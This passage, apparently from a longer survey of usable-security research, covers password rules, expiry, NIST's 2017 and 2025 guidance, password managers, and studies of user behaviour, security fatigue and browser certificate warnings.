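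This is correct for passwords that a computer picks at random, but people start from a word. NIST's current rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), give the example of someone who would have liked to use "password". If the site requires a capital letter and a number, this person is likely to choose "Password1", or "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol.

Suppose an attacker expects a password to be a dictionary word with a capital first letter, plus one digit and one symbol in either order. With 250,000 words, ten digits and 32 symbols, there are at most 250,000 × 10 × 32 × 2 = 160 million possibilities. That is about 40 million times fewer than for eight random characters, although both kinds of password satisfy the same rule.

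Temoshok and colleagues write that attackers with a stolen file can now compute many billions of hashes a second. At ten billion hashes a second, searching the random passwords would take about eight days, and searching the word-based ones would take about a sixtieth of a second. Slow hashing lengthens both times by the same factor.

*Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* reports that NIST once estimated about 30 bits of entropy for an eight-character password that used all four types of character and wasn't based on a dictionary word. Eight random characters would have nearly 53 bits. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 30 bits is about a billion. Many users' passwords would take fewer guesses than that, because people tend to choose the same ones and attackers try those first.

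Guessing at a login page is different because a well-run site blocks an account after a limited number of failures. An attacker with a hundred tries can test only a tiny fraction of 160 million possibilities, but may well try "Password1!". Banning the most popular passwords therefore helps more here than requiring another symbol.

### The reasoning behind expiry

A separate argument for forced password changes is that an attacker who has secretly learned a password can use it only until the owner changes it. Similarly, if it takes a year to crack a stolen file of password hashes and everyone changes passwords every three months, most of the passwords the attacker recovers will be out of date. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) traces the practice back at least to a 1985 Defense Department guideline.

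Expiry helps less against an attacker who keeps guessing the current password. Suppose trying every possibility would take a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it within the year. If the owner picks a new random one every three months, the attacker has a one-in-four chance of finding it each quarter, and still succeeds within the year 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

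All of this assumes that the new password has nothing to do with the old one.

### Users at two companies

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) asked people what they did when they had to follow such rules. They received 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of a technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction company.

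Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from half to all of them. One employee explained that he had to write his password down because "I was forced into changing it every month".

Half of the respondents also linked their passwords through some common element. When forced to change passwords, many people numbered them (name1, name2, name3). They did this to comply, but similar items are easy to confuse in memory, so people forgot which version was current and wrote it down after all.

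Many users did not know what made a password weak. One thought a stranger would have little chance of guessing his wife's maiden name, which appalled the company's security department. Interviewees tended to imagine an attacker who was after them personally, and thought themselves too unimportant to target. But an attacker testing a dictionary against a whole file of hashes will take any password that matches. The security departments had explained none of this, partly because they believed the less people knew about security, the safer it was.

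Some of the rules also clashed with the way people worked. The technology company required individual passwords for work that people did in groups, partly so that it could trace who had done what. Only one user had considered that anyone might be tracing them, and that user used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong. At the construction company, staff objected to sharing a group password for personal things like their email.

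Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security departments impose rules without knowing how people work, and people who find the rules unworkable get around them. The departments discover this, conclude that users are careless by nature, and bring in stricter rules that take more effort, so users evade those too. One interviewee said he couldn't remember his password and everybody knew it was on a note in his drawer, so he might as well stick it on the screen.

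These are self-reports, and employees have an obvious reason to blame the rules for their habits. Adams and Sasse also had no comparison group without forced changes. But staff at the construction company, who could see threats around them, took exemplary care of their passwords, which is hard to explain if users are careless by nature. The technology company had commissioned the work because resetting forgotten passwords was costing it money. It later began advising anyone whose password its own cracking program could break, and decided to give people with many passwords a single login for several systems.

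### Measurements of reuse, expiry and length

By the 2000s, researchers could measure password habits without relying on what people said about them. Florêncio and Herley's *A Large-Scale Study of Web Password Habits* (2007) used a browser toolbar component that recorded when a user typed the same password at more than one site. Over about three months, 544,960 copies ran on the computers of people who had agreed to take part. The average user had about 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, used each password at 3.9 sites, and typed eight passwords a day. The great majority of passwords contained only lower-case letters unless a site required more.

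The counts are rough because some people used several computers, and someone who tried three passwords before finding the right one could appear to use all three at that site. Still, only large errors would change the overall conclusion. A rule that seems reasonable at one site may seem less so to a person with 25 accounts. Reuse also creates a danger that no composition rule can reduce, since a thief who steals a password from one site can try it at the others. Florêncio and Herley also point out that phishing collects strong passwords as easily as weak ones.

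Zhang and colleagues tested password expiry directly. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where they worked, made everyone change passwords every three months. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. The researchers obtained the hashes of 51,141 old passwords from 10,374 closed accounts and cracked 31,075 of the passwords.

They then tested how well an attacker who knew one password could guess a later one. Their program made the kind of small changes people make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or moving the digits to the front. The most successful single change was replacing a 1 with a 2. An attacker with a file of hashes could find the later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. An attacker at a login page could get into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.

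These percentages apply to the 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had cracked a usable earlier password. The accounts they left out probably had stronger passwords, but even if the attack had failed on all of them, it would have worked on about 31% of all accounts. Expiry still stopped this attack on 59% of the accounts studied.

A strong password helped less than one might expect. The attack worked on 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth by estimated password strength, and 40% in the strongest fifth. The researchers suggest that people who have put effort into a good password may be unwilling to repeat it three months later, though they say this needs more testing.

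If people respond so predictably to rules about symbols and password changes, a rule about length might work better. In *Of Passwords and People*, Egelman, Komanduri and colleagues (2011) gave each participant in an online study one of five policies. One required only eight characters, another required only sixteen, and the strictest eight-character policy also required a mixture of character types. The sixteen-character passwords were less predictable than the eight-character mixtures, and participants found them easier to create. Participants created the passwords for a study rather than for their own accounts, but that was true under every policy, so it should affect the comparison less than the absolute results.

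### Passwords in the working day

In 2010, Inglesant and Sasse, in *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, returned to the workplace to see whether anything had improved. They asked 32 staff at a university and a financial company to keep a diary of every password they used for a working week, then interviewed them. Both employers demanded characters of at least three types, but their policies differed in other ways:

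| | University | Financial company |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 or 8 characters | At least 6 |
| Forced change | Every 4 months | Every 90 days |
| New password | Not similar to the last 12 | Not identical to the last 9 |
| Staff who wrote down their main password | 9 of 15 | 0 of 17 |

The university blocked the numbering trick, and most of its staff wrote the password down instead. The company allowed small changes, so its staff could remember their passwords, but Zhang and colleagues had found that such changes are easy to guess. Forced expiry thus tended to leave an organisation with passwords that were either written down or predictable. The comparison is imperfect because 12 of the 17 people at the company worked in its security team.

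At the university, anyone who forgot their password had to contact the helpdesk, and the replacement took up to two hours to reach every system. One person kept ignoring reminders to change her password because she was too busy to risk being locked out. The eight-character limit also ruled out longer passwords that people might have remembered more easily.

Other demands caused little trouble. Staff at the financial company had to lock their computers whenever they left their desks, and the diaries recorded 317 occasions when they typed a password to get back in. They did not mind much, since they had already stopped work for something like fetching a drink. The timing of password interruptions seems to matter as well as their frequency.

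Some of the weakest passwords fell outside both policies. Staff who had to protect a file before emailing it would pick a word they could see, such as the name on a passing truck, and then email the password too. Some passwords for shared files had stayed the same for years because telling everyone a new one was too much trouble.

Inglesant and Sasse concluded that organisations should treat people's willingness to comply as limited, and use strict rules only where attackers could realistically crack a password. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* answers the question of whether authentication had become more usable since 1999 with a resounding "no".

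### The change in official advice

The rules had official backing from early on. Adams and Sasse cite US federal standards that recommended larger character sets, frequent changes and individual ownership of passwords. NIST later gave similar advice in guidelines it has since revised. Those guidelines called for strict complexity rules, regular resets and limits on reusing old passwords, according to *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors.

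NIST reversed this in June 2017. The revised *NIST Special Publication 800-63* told organisations they "should not" impose composition rules or make people change passwords periodically. NIST uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so an agency could still keep the old rules if it had a reason.

The next revision, in July 2025, changed both to "shall not" and raised the minimum length. Schneier's *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules* reproduces a 2024 draft that would have required eight characters and only recommended fifteen. The final version requires fifteen when a password is the only means of authentication.

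Temoshok and colleagues set out the current rules for passwords that a service checks centrally. The service must:

- require at least 15 characters if the password is the only proof of identity, or at least 8 if the user also needs something else, such as a code from a phone;
- compare each new password with a list of common, expected or stolen ones, reject any match, and explain why;
- offer guidance on choosing a strong password;
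- limit the number of failed login attempts;
- allow password managers and automatic filling;
- check the whole password and not just the beginning;
- store passwords salted and hashed; and
- force a change if there is evidence that someone else has the password.

It must not:

- demand particular types of character;
- require periodic changes;
- store a hint that a stranger could see; or
- ask for things like the name of a first pet when people choose a password.

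NIST also recommends allowing at least 64 characters, accepting spaces and every printable character, and letting people paste a password in. It further recommends offering to show the password as the user types it, which Multics was designed to prevent. This option helps someone alone with a phone, who mostly needs to know whether they have made a typing mistake.

An appendix gives the reasons, which follow the research closely. Analyses of stolen password databases had found that composition rules helped less than expected and made passwords much harder to use and remember. Users react to difficult rules with workarounds that undo the benefit. Temoshok and colleagues think that blocklists, limits on guessing, secure storage and machine-generated passwords do more than composition rules to stop modern guessing attacks. They add that complexity does nothing against phishing or software that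 records keystrokes.

They also warn against making the blocklist too long. It needs to block only the passwords that an attacker would try before running out of attempts, and blocking more than that mostly frustrates people.

The case for length is partly arithmetic. Fifteen random lower-case letters allow about 250,000 times as many possibilities as eight random characters from the whole keyboard. But people don't choose random letters. Someone can meet the minimum by typing "password1" twice, and the service will reject it only if that exact string is on its list of banned passwords. Fifteen characters is also a lot to type on a phone. The new minimum could therefore produce predictable habits of its own, although using a phrase of several words is a better way to meet it than adding a symbol at the end was to meet the old rules.

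### Password managers

Users can also rely on a password manager, which generates a long random password for each site, stores the passwords in encrypted form, and fills in the right one at login. They usually have to remember only one master password, or can unlock the manager with a fingerprint.

A password manager lets ordinary people use random passwords, which are hard to guess. It also removes the need for reuse, since 25 different passwords are no more trouble than one. A manager that checks a site's address before filling in a password also gives some protection against phishing, though a user who thinks the manager has failed can still copy the password into a fake site by hand.

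In 2007, Florêncio and Herley found little sign that password managers were widely used. Some websites made them harder to use by blocking pasted passwords. NIST now requires services to allow them. Temoshok and colleagues cite research in which people who used managers were more likely to have strong passwords, particularly if the manager included a generator. This could partly be because people who install a manager may already care more about security. The generator's advantage is easier to credit, because it chooses the password for the user.

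The drawback of a password manager is that a thief who gets into it gets every password, and a user who forgets the master password may lose them all. For most people it is probably still worth the risk, because an attacker who steals a reused password from one website can already try it everywhere else.

A password manager comes close to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked for in 1975, because its users routinely apply good protection without having to think about it. But a convincing fake site can still steal their passwords, which is why several companies now want to replace passwords altogether.

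### The case for the old rules

*Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* cites several studies in which composition rules generally made passwords harder to crack than no rules at all. An organisation that drops the rules without replacing them may end up with passwords like those in the 1979 collection. When NIST dropped them, it also called for a longer minimum length, a blocklist and a limit on guessing, so an organisation that only drops the rules, which is the popular part of the advice, has not followed NIST's guidance.

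Password strength also matters more in some places than others. Someone who steals an encrypted file can guess at its password for as long as they like, with no login page to limit their attempts. Inglesant and Sasse, who criticized strict policies, accepted that weak passwords were a bad choice for protecting data such as student records or staff benefits. A long random password, preferably chosen by a machine, makes sense in such cases.

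The best argument for password expiry is that a scheduled change will sometimes shut out an intruder nobody has noticed. NIST requires a change when there is evidence of compromise, but an organisation that is bad at detecting break-ins will seldom have such evidence. However, an intruder who has had access for weeks may already have taken what they wanted, and one who got the password by recording keystrokes will record the new one too.

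Changing a password is most clearly worthwhile when several people share it. Morris and Thompson thought former employees might be the most important risk, and some Unix sites had an extra code that everyone typed before logging in. Changing that code kept out people who had left. But the sensible time to change a shared password is when somebody leaves, which may not match a fixed schedule.

### Adoption of the new advice

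It is unclear how many organisations had dropped the old rules by 2026. NIST's requirements apply to federal agencies and are optional for everyone else. In the July 2025 guideline, Temoshok and colleagues still say that many services reject passwords containing spaces or various special characters, contrary to NIST's recommendation, but give no count. The change from "should not" to "shall not" also suggests that eight years of recommending had not been enough, though NIST may simply have become more certain of the evidence.

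Progress is likely to be slow. Keeping a 90-day expiry takes no work because the setting is already there, while replacing it properly means adding a blocklist and getting better at detecting stolen passwords. An administrator who abolishes expiry may also have to answer for the next break-in. If expiry stays, users lose a few minutes at each password change, but that time rarely appears in anyone's budget.

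## How usable security became a research field

In the 1990s, researchers who studied passwords and encrypted email had no conference or textbook of their own. Whitten and Tygar presented their PGP experiment to security specialists, and Adams and Sasse published their password interviews in a general computing magazine. Ten years later, researchers in the area met every summer and debated how to do the research properly.

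### From a proposal to a field

In 1996, Zurko and Simon called for user-centred security. They wanted researchers to run ordinary usability tests on secure systems, add security to software that people already found easy to use, and design security around users' needs. They had tried the third approach in MAP, a six-month project that let people control access to files by writing rules. They expected rules to be closer than lists of names to the way people describe their own policies, much as Saltzer had hoped in 1974.

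MAP's developers built it on existing software to save time and kept that software's definition of a group. As a result, a rule that listed no groups applied to all of a file's groups, which they admitted was awkward. A user who left the list blank might have wrongly expected the rule to do nothing.

Zurko later gave a talk on user-centred security, subtitled "Oxymoron or Inevitability?", that described a conflict between the cultures of usability and security. Clare-Marie Karat's "User's Bill of Rights" represented the usability side. It begins with the principle that the user is always right and that any problem with using a system is the system's fault. Security specialists could not easily adopt this principle unchanged because some users are attackers.

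In 2003 researchers from both fields met at a workshop on security and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The *HCI & Security Systems Workshop Summary* lists what makes security unusual: success is invisible, designs must withstand active adversaries, and security is almost always a secondary task for users. It adds that research combining the two fields cannot offer the mathematical proofs that security specialists prefer.

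The same year, the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, named four grand challenges for information security, one of which was security that ordinary users can understand. In July 2005, Garfinkel and Miller presented *Johnny 2* at the first Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) in Pittsburgh. Lorrie Cranor and Simson Garfinkel also published a collection of papers that year, *Security and Usability*, which gave newcomers a single place to start. In an essay on the grand challenge, Zurko judged the subject "on the brink" of becoming an established part of both parent fields.

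Usable security has since become a research field. The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, a reference work published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has a chapter by Sasse and Rashid (2021), *Human Factors*, which Cranor and Zurko reviewed. NIST's current password rules also rest heavily on the field's findings. But in *Human Factors in Security Research*, a review of work from 2008 to 2018, Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues (2021) note that researchers have paid less attention to experts, such as system operators and software developers, than to regular users. This gap matters because an expert's mistake can affect many systems at once.

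### The problem of method

Security is awkward to study because it is usually a secondary task. If a researcher asks someone to check whether a website is genuine, checking becomes the main task, and the person will probably do it more carefully than at home. If the researcher says nothing about security, the person may assume the university has taken care of it. Participants also usually have nothing to lose, since researchers can't ethically put their savings at risk.

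Role-play deals with some of this. Whitten and Tygar gave people a political campaign to run so that they had a reason to send a secret, but the secret belonged to a fictional candidate. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier study in which Whalen and Inkpen used an eye tracker to see whether people looked at a browser's security signs while shopping with invented card details. Many did not look until the researchers told them to behave securely, because "it was not their own data".

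Studies are more realistic when they deceive people in their ordinary lives. In one experiment that Schechter and colleagues review, researchers sent students phishing emails that seemed to come from a close friend, and 72% responded, compared with 16% when the email seemed to come from a stranger. The researchers had not asked for consent beforehand, and many students felt angry and violated.

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz used a gentler method that put nobody's password at risk. They sent members of an auction site messages that looked like phishing but that people could answer only by logging in to the real site. On average, 11% logged in. The experiment tested how people judge a suspicious message, but not whether they would recognise a fake website.

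### The bank login study

Schechter and colleagues wanted to watch people use their own bank passwords during an apparent attack and find out whether role-play changes the result. They recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard, nearly all of them students, and paid each $25. Nineteen played a doctor doing some banking. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions included an extra paragraph saying that he wanted to keep his password safe. The other 28 used their own accounts and received no hint that the study was about security.

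Each participant sat alone at a laptop and looked up harmless facts, such as whether the number of pennies in the account balance was odd or even. A program on the laptop altered the bank's pages before the browser displayed them. The connection to the bank stayed encrypted because the researchers had decided they could deceive participants only into thinking they were less safe than they were.

The signs of attack grew more obvious with each login. First, the program removed the lock icon and the "https" in the address, which show that a connection is encrypted. Next, it removed the site-authentication image, a picture the customer had chosen and the bank displayed above the password box. Customers were supposed to withhold the password if the picture was missing. A notice in its place, with "maintenance" misspelled, said that the bank was upgrading the feature. Finally, a full-page browser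 warning advised against continuing to the site.

| Sign of attack | Typed password: role-play | Typed password: role-play with security paragraph | Typed password: own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock icon and "https" missing | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm.

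The picture did almost nothing to protect customers. Three people refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, so the study may have lost some of the most careful customers. But even if they had all used their own accounts and stopped at the missing picture, 23 of 28 people would still have typed their passwords. One participant ignored the final warning because he thought he had seen the right picture, so the feature may have made some people less careful.

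The evidence on role-play is weaker. At the full-page warning, 63% of all role-players went ahead, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts. Schechter and colleagues concluded that role-play makes people significantly less careful, but only two of their four comparisons were statistically significant, both narrowly (p = 0.037 and 0.038, against a threshold of 0.05). The simplest comparison, between plain role-play and own accounts, was not significant (p = 0.184). They also excluded three own-account users who said they had typed their passwords when the program had recorded nothing. Counting those three as having gone ahead would raise the 36% to 44%. It is still quite likely that people take better care of their own money than a fictional doctor's, but this study doesn't show how much better.

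Patrick objected in *Commentary on new usable security research* that the study overestimated how often people ignore such signs, because it misjudged how taking part in research affects people. Schechter and colleagues themselves conceded that participants may have felt safe at a university, or obliged to finish the tasks for their $25. But a customer at home with a bill due that day may be even more eager to log in than the participants were.

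Patrick's objection is strongest for the full-page warning, which nobody could miss and which people may have overridden to please the researchers. It is less convincing for the lock icon. Each task sheet asked about any difficulties, so an obedient participant who noticed the missing icon could have typed the password and still mentioned it, but no participant did.

### Records of ordinary behaviour

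Researchers can study records of what people do without staging anything, as Florêncio and Herley did with their browser toolbar. In *Transforming the “Weakest Link”*, Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich analysed six months of helpdesk records of forgotten passwords at BT, the British telephone company. BT's security staff blamed the rising number of resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", whom they defined as people needing six or more a month. In the records, everyone else accounted for 91.7% of resets. Temporary staff made 30% of the repeat offenders' calls, largely because of administrative problems.

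Sasse and colleagues inferred that more than 90% of users could not cope with their passwords, which doesn't follow because the figure is a share of resets, not of people. Somebody who needed five resets a month would have counted as normal. But the records did refute the theory that a few careless users caused most of the resets.

Such records seldom show why something happened, so the team also sent out questionnaires, held interviews and logged 32 students' attempts to use a coursework system. They found that people rarely forgot a password completely. Instead, people got it slightly wrong, or typed an old password or one for a different system. A helpdesk would have recorded all of these as forgotten passwords, but having fewer passwords would help someone who confuses them more than having a better memory would.

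### Cranor's human in the loop

By 2008 there were enough findings of this kind that designers needed a way to organise them. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor offered a checklist for any system that relies on a person to perform a security task. She adapted it from research on warnings of all kinds, which dates back at least to tests of railway signal colours at Yale between 1904 and 1906.

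The process starts with a communication, which may be a warning, a notice, a status indicator, a piece of training or a policy. It can be passive, like an icon that changes colour, or active, like a page that stops people from working until they respond. A security failure can then occur at any of these points:

1. Delivery: the person must notice the message and attend to it for long enough to take it in. Other windows and the work in hand compete for attention, and an attacker may hide or imitate the message. Habituation, the decline in attention to a signal that people see repeatedly without consequence, also does its damage here.
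2. Processing: the person must understand the message and know what to do about it. Someone may grasp that a file is dangerous and have no idea how to get rid of it.
3. Application: the person must remember the message when it matters and recognise new situations that it covers. A lesson about fake emails is of limited use to someone who doesn't think to apply it to a text message. A warning that appears at the moment of danger mostly avoids this problem.
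4. Intention: the person must believe the message and think that acting on it is worth the interruption. Earlier false alarms make this less likely.
5. Capability: the person must be able to do what the message asks, such as memorising a random string.
6. Behaviour: the person must carry out the action correctly and be able to tell that it worked. Users of Windows XP who changed the permissions on a file had trouble working out who could now open it.

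Cranor warned that people may skip or repeat steps, and that age, education and experience affect every step. Experts, for instance, understand more of a warning but may also convince themselves not to obey it. Even correct behaviour can fail if it is predictable. In one system where students chose a set of faces as a password, they tended to pick attractive faces of their own race, which made the passwords much easier to guess.

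The checklist is useful because different failures need different remedies. When Cranor applied it to password policies, she found that most people knew and understood the rules. The critical failure was a lack of capability, because people can't remember that many passwords. A single login for several systems would therefore help a lot, while more training would do little.

Before looking for failures, Cranor wanted designers to list every task that security requires of people and try to automate it. Early antivirus programs prompted users to decide what to do about each virus. Later ones quarantined the infected file automatically, which was sensible because most users didn't know what to choose. People should keep a task when it depends on something only they know, such as whether they were expecting an odd-looking attachment from a colleague, or when automation would be too expensive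 or restrictive.

She also advised repeating the process. A designer may reject an automatic method because it makes mistakes, then test users and find that they make more. Designers should compare the automatic method with what people actually do, not what a careful person would do.

The framework does not predict how often these failures will happen, and Cranor left it to later work to show that engineers would build better systems by using the framework. It also assumes that people should usually follow the message's instructions. Two papers from about the same time questioned that assumption.

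### The compliance budget

Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham proposed the compliance budget in 2008, after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Employees weighed the trouble a rule would cause them, such as lost time or missed deadlines, against what they and the company would gain. They would put up with a certain amount of trouble for the company's sake, but started to evade the rules once they reached that limit.

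How burdensome a security rule is depends on what else the company asks of its employees. A minute spent encrypting a memory stick may be acceptable to someone who has had an easy morning, but too much for someone who has already changed two passwords and called the helpdesk. Managers should therefore be as careful in asking for employees' effort as in spending money, and can make that effort go further by making rules easier to follow. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) reports that staff routinely ignored a requirement to encrypt sensitive data on laptops and portable drives.

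Interviews with 17 people can show that employees reason in this way, though people do tend to justify what they have already done. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of 126 employees' reasons for disobeying policies, again found that they saw security as conflicting with productive work. But interviews can't easily show that employees have a single budget. If they do, adding a burdensome rule should make them less likely to obey unrelated ones, and testing that would require changing the rules for some employees and not others. The office workers who cheerfully retyped their passwords after every coffee break also suggest that the same effort can be more or less burdensome depending on when it comes.

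### Herley's arithmetic

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, went further and argued that people who ignore security advice are generally right to do so. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Advice is worthwhile only if the total time people spend on it is worth less than the harm it prevents.

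His main example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He supposes that this takes one minute a day:

| Quantity | Herley's figure |
|---|---|
| US adults online | 180 million |
| Value of an hour of their time | $14.50, twice the minimum wage |
| Cost of a minute a day for a year | 180 million × $14.50 × 365/60 = $15.9 billion |
| Money lost to phishing in a year | $60 million |
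| Users who fall victim in a year | 0.37% |
| Time each victim spends clearing up | 10 hours |
| Value of all that time | $96 million |

Phishing therefore costs about $156 million a year in money and time, and following the advice would cost about a hundred times as much, even if it worked perfectly. The comparison doesn't depend on the wage used to value users' time. In time alone, the average user spends 2.2 minutes a year cleaning up after phishing and would spend 365 minutes a year avoiding it.

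Some of these inputs are uncertain. The minute a day and the ten hours are assumptions, and the $60 million comes from earlier work by Herley and Florêncio, who thought other people's estimates were greatly exaggerated. But the conclusion would hold even if the inputs were far off. If phishing took $3 billion a year, fifty times Herley's figure, a minute of each user's time a day would still cost about five times as much. Using Herley's own numbers, advice that eliminated phishing would be worth at most about three and a half minutes of each user's time per year, or 0.6 seconds a day.

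Herley made some slips elsewhere. He calculates that advice that halves the risk of phishing should take less than 0.36 seconds a day to save time overall, but that is the limit for advice that removes the risk entirely. The correct limit is 0.18 seconds. In a calculation about passwords, he quotes a PayPal executive who put total fraud at 41 basis points, or 0.41%, but then uses 0.49% of the company's revenue to estimate losses of $8.8 million. Payment companies usually state fraud as a share of the money they process, which is far more than their revenue. If the executive meant that, the losses were many times larger, and Herley's limit of about a minute a year for all of PayPal's security advice is much too strict. The phishing calculation does not use the fraud figure.

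### Objections to the arithmetic

The losses in Herley's table are those that remain despite whatever care people already take. If everyone stopped looking at web addresses, phishing would succeed more often and criminals would do more of it. So $156 million a year is the most that extra care could save, but it does not measure the value of existing care.

The same difficulty affects Herley's claim that there is no evidence that a certificate error (a browser's warning that it cannot confirm a site's identity) has ever saved anyone from harm. He says himself that phishing sites avoid certificates so as not to trigger the warning, so the warning does have some effect on attackers. But it may only push them to unencrypted pages, which nobody in the bank study seemed to mind.

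An average can also hide rare disasters. Herley replies that experts focus on the worst case while users respond to what usually happens, and that for phishing the worst case is about 270 times worse than the average. People sensibly pay more than their expected loss for insurance, because losing their life savings would hurt them far more than many small premiums, but few would pay a hundred times the expected loss. To justify a minute a day of everyone's time, disasters missing from his estimate would have to cost nearly $16 billion a year, equivalent to about 157,000 people each losing $100,000. Someone would probably have noticed losses that large. The average doesn't apply to people who face much more danger than most, such as a company's finance director or a journalist with secret sources, and they should take more care.

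Carelessness can harm other people too. Herley points out that American banks refund most victims of fraud, and that federal rules generally limit a customer's liability to $50 if they report the loss within two days. This gives customers a good reason not to bother with precautions, but the bank then pays for the loss. His phishing calculation accounts for this by counting all the money stolen, whether the customer or the bank loses it.

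Herley's argument leaves out harm to strangers. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes a spam campaign of 350 million messages that earned $2,731 in sales. If 1% reached an inbox and each wasted two seconds, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000. Criminals send much of their spam from infected home computers, so advice that prevented infections would also protect many people besides the owner. At work, a single stolen password can expose everyone's files.

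Other advice takes little effort to follow. Turning on automatic updates takes a few minutes once, and the benefit lasts for years. Herley accepts this. He opposes judging advice by its benefits alone, and wants security experts to rank their advice, retire what is out of date and aim the rest at the people most at risk. He praises a scheme that replaces phishing pages with a short lesson, so that only people who have just clicked on a bad link spend time on it. He also warns readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

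It is less clear whether users are being rational or just lucky. Herley treats their behaviour as evidence that they have weighed the effort of following security advice and found it too great. But many of the users Adams and Sasse studied did not know what made a password weak, which suggests that they did not understand the risks well. By Herley's figures, someone who ignores all security advice will be right to ignore most of it, but will also miss the few easy precautions that are worth taking.

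### Security fatigue

Interviews by NIST researchers suggest that people also ignore security advice out of weariness, not just calculation. The researchers asked 40 people what they did online, how they saw computer security, and which security tools and icons they knew. They didn't ask about weariness, but it kept coming up. CyberScoop quotes one of the researchers, Mary Theofanos, describing an "overwhelming feeling of weariness throughout all of the data". Many interviewees thought that the bank or the shop was responsible for protecting their data, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NIST Survey Suggests Online Users Suffer from Security Fatigue*.

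Because the researchers did not raise the subject of fatigue, they are unlikely to have prompted people to mention it. But they also did not measure it. They identified it afterwards by sorting through what people had said, and interviews with 40 volunteers can't support CyberScoop's statement that a majority of computer users suffer from it. The interviews were also about five years old when the study came out in 2016. BreachExchange's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* dates them to early 2011 and places them in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania.

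Fatigue and rational rejection both lead people to ignore advice. If people weigh effort against benefit, as Herley thinks, they should accept a precaution that is clearly worth the trouble. But if they are worn out, they may reject even that, because they have stopped listening. The NIST researchers recommended asking users to make fewer security decisions, making the right choice simple, and presenting similar decisions in the same way each time. These measures would help in either case.

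### Whether usability and security trade off

Herley treats effort as necessary for security, but in 1996 Zurko and Simon rejected the common assumption that making a system safer must make it harder to use. They thought this impression came from a long history of secure systems that nobody had tried to make usable.

One of their examples concerns the privacy of new files. On Unix, users set a default for each session. People who moved from public to private work were unlikely to remember to change it, so they could easily leave private files open to others. Multics was safer and took less effort because it set the default for each directory, so anything saved in a private directory was private from the start.

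Other cases are harder to judge. Sasse and colleagues argued that letting people use one password for several systems could improve security, because they could then remember a strong one. But reusing a password also carries well-known risks.

Some of the disagreement over whether security conflicts with usability is about what counts as security. A rule that requires a different random password for every account is very secure if people follow it, but much less so if they write the passwords down and keep them under a mouse mat. Many of the supposed trade-offs disappear when designers judge a mechanism by the protection people actually get from it.

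They don't all disappear, as Zurko and Simon acknowledged in the case of least privilege. Giving users only the access they need for a task limits the damage from mistakes and malicious programs. But people switch between tasks all day, the computer cannot detect which one they are doing, and they find it frustrating to keep turning on privileges they know they are entitled to.

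## Browser security warnings

Browsers often cannot distinguish an attack from a harmless error, so they display a warning and leave the user to decide whether to continue to the page. Early laboratory studies suggested that most people clicked through almost any warning. Records of ordinary browsing later showed that this was true of only one of the six warnings researchers measured.

### What a certificate warning means

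Most web pages now travel over HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. Encryption alone is not enough, because an attacker between the user and the site could pose as the site and hold the key. *Improving SSL Warnings* (SSL is an old name for the encryption behind HTTPS), by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), lists real attacks in which users saw browser warnings. Syrians saw warnings when their telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and Chinese users saw them during attacks on Google and the code-sharing site GitHub.

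A site proves its identity with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, describe how this works:

1. The site's administrator obtains a certificate signed by an authority.
2. When a browser connects, the site's server sends the certificate.
3. The browser checks that a chain of signatures links the certificate to an authority that the device already trusts. It also checks that the certificate names the right site and is within its dates.

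If any check fails, the browser cannot verify who is at the other end, so it displays a warning instead of loading the page.

Chrome users see hundreds of millions of these warnings a month when nobody is attacking them. To find out why, Acer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, analysed 361 million error reports that users had volunteered over a year. The main causes were mundane:

- Wrong clocks: a computer whose clock is a month slow will reject a certificate issued last week, because it seems not to be valid yet. This caused a third of the warnings on Windows.
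- Incomplete certificates: some servers left out the intermediate certificates that link their own to a trusted authority. Windows and Mac computers fetched the missing ones automatically, but Android phones did not, and this caused 36% of their warnings.
- Expired certificates: more than half of these had expired less than 30 days earlier, so somebody had probably just forgotten to renew them.
- Network login pages: hotel and airport Wi-Fi often intercepts a request for a website and substitutes its own login page. To a browser, this looks the same as an attack.

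Login pages accounted for about 1% to 5% of reports, depending on the type of device, but they often blocked the report as well as the website. The researchers examined 100 reports that their software could not explain and found that 22 came from login pages.

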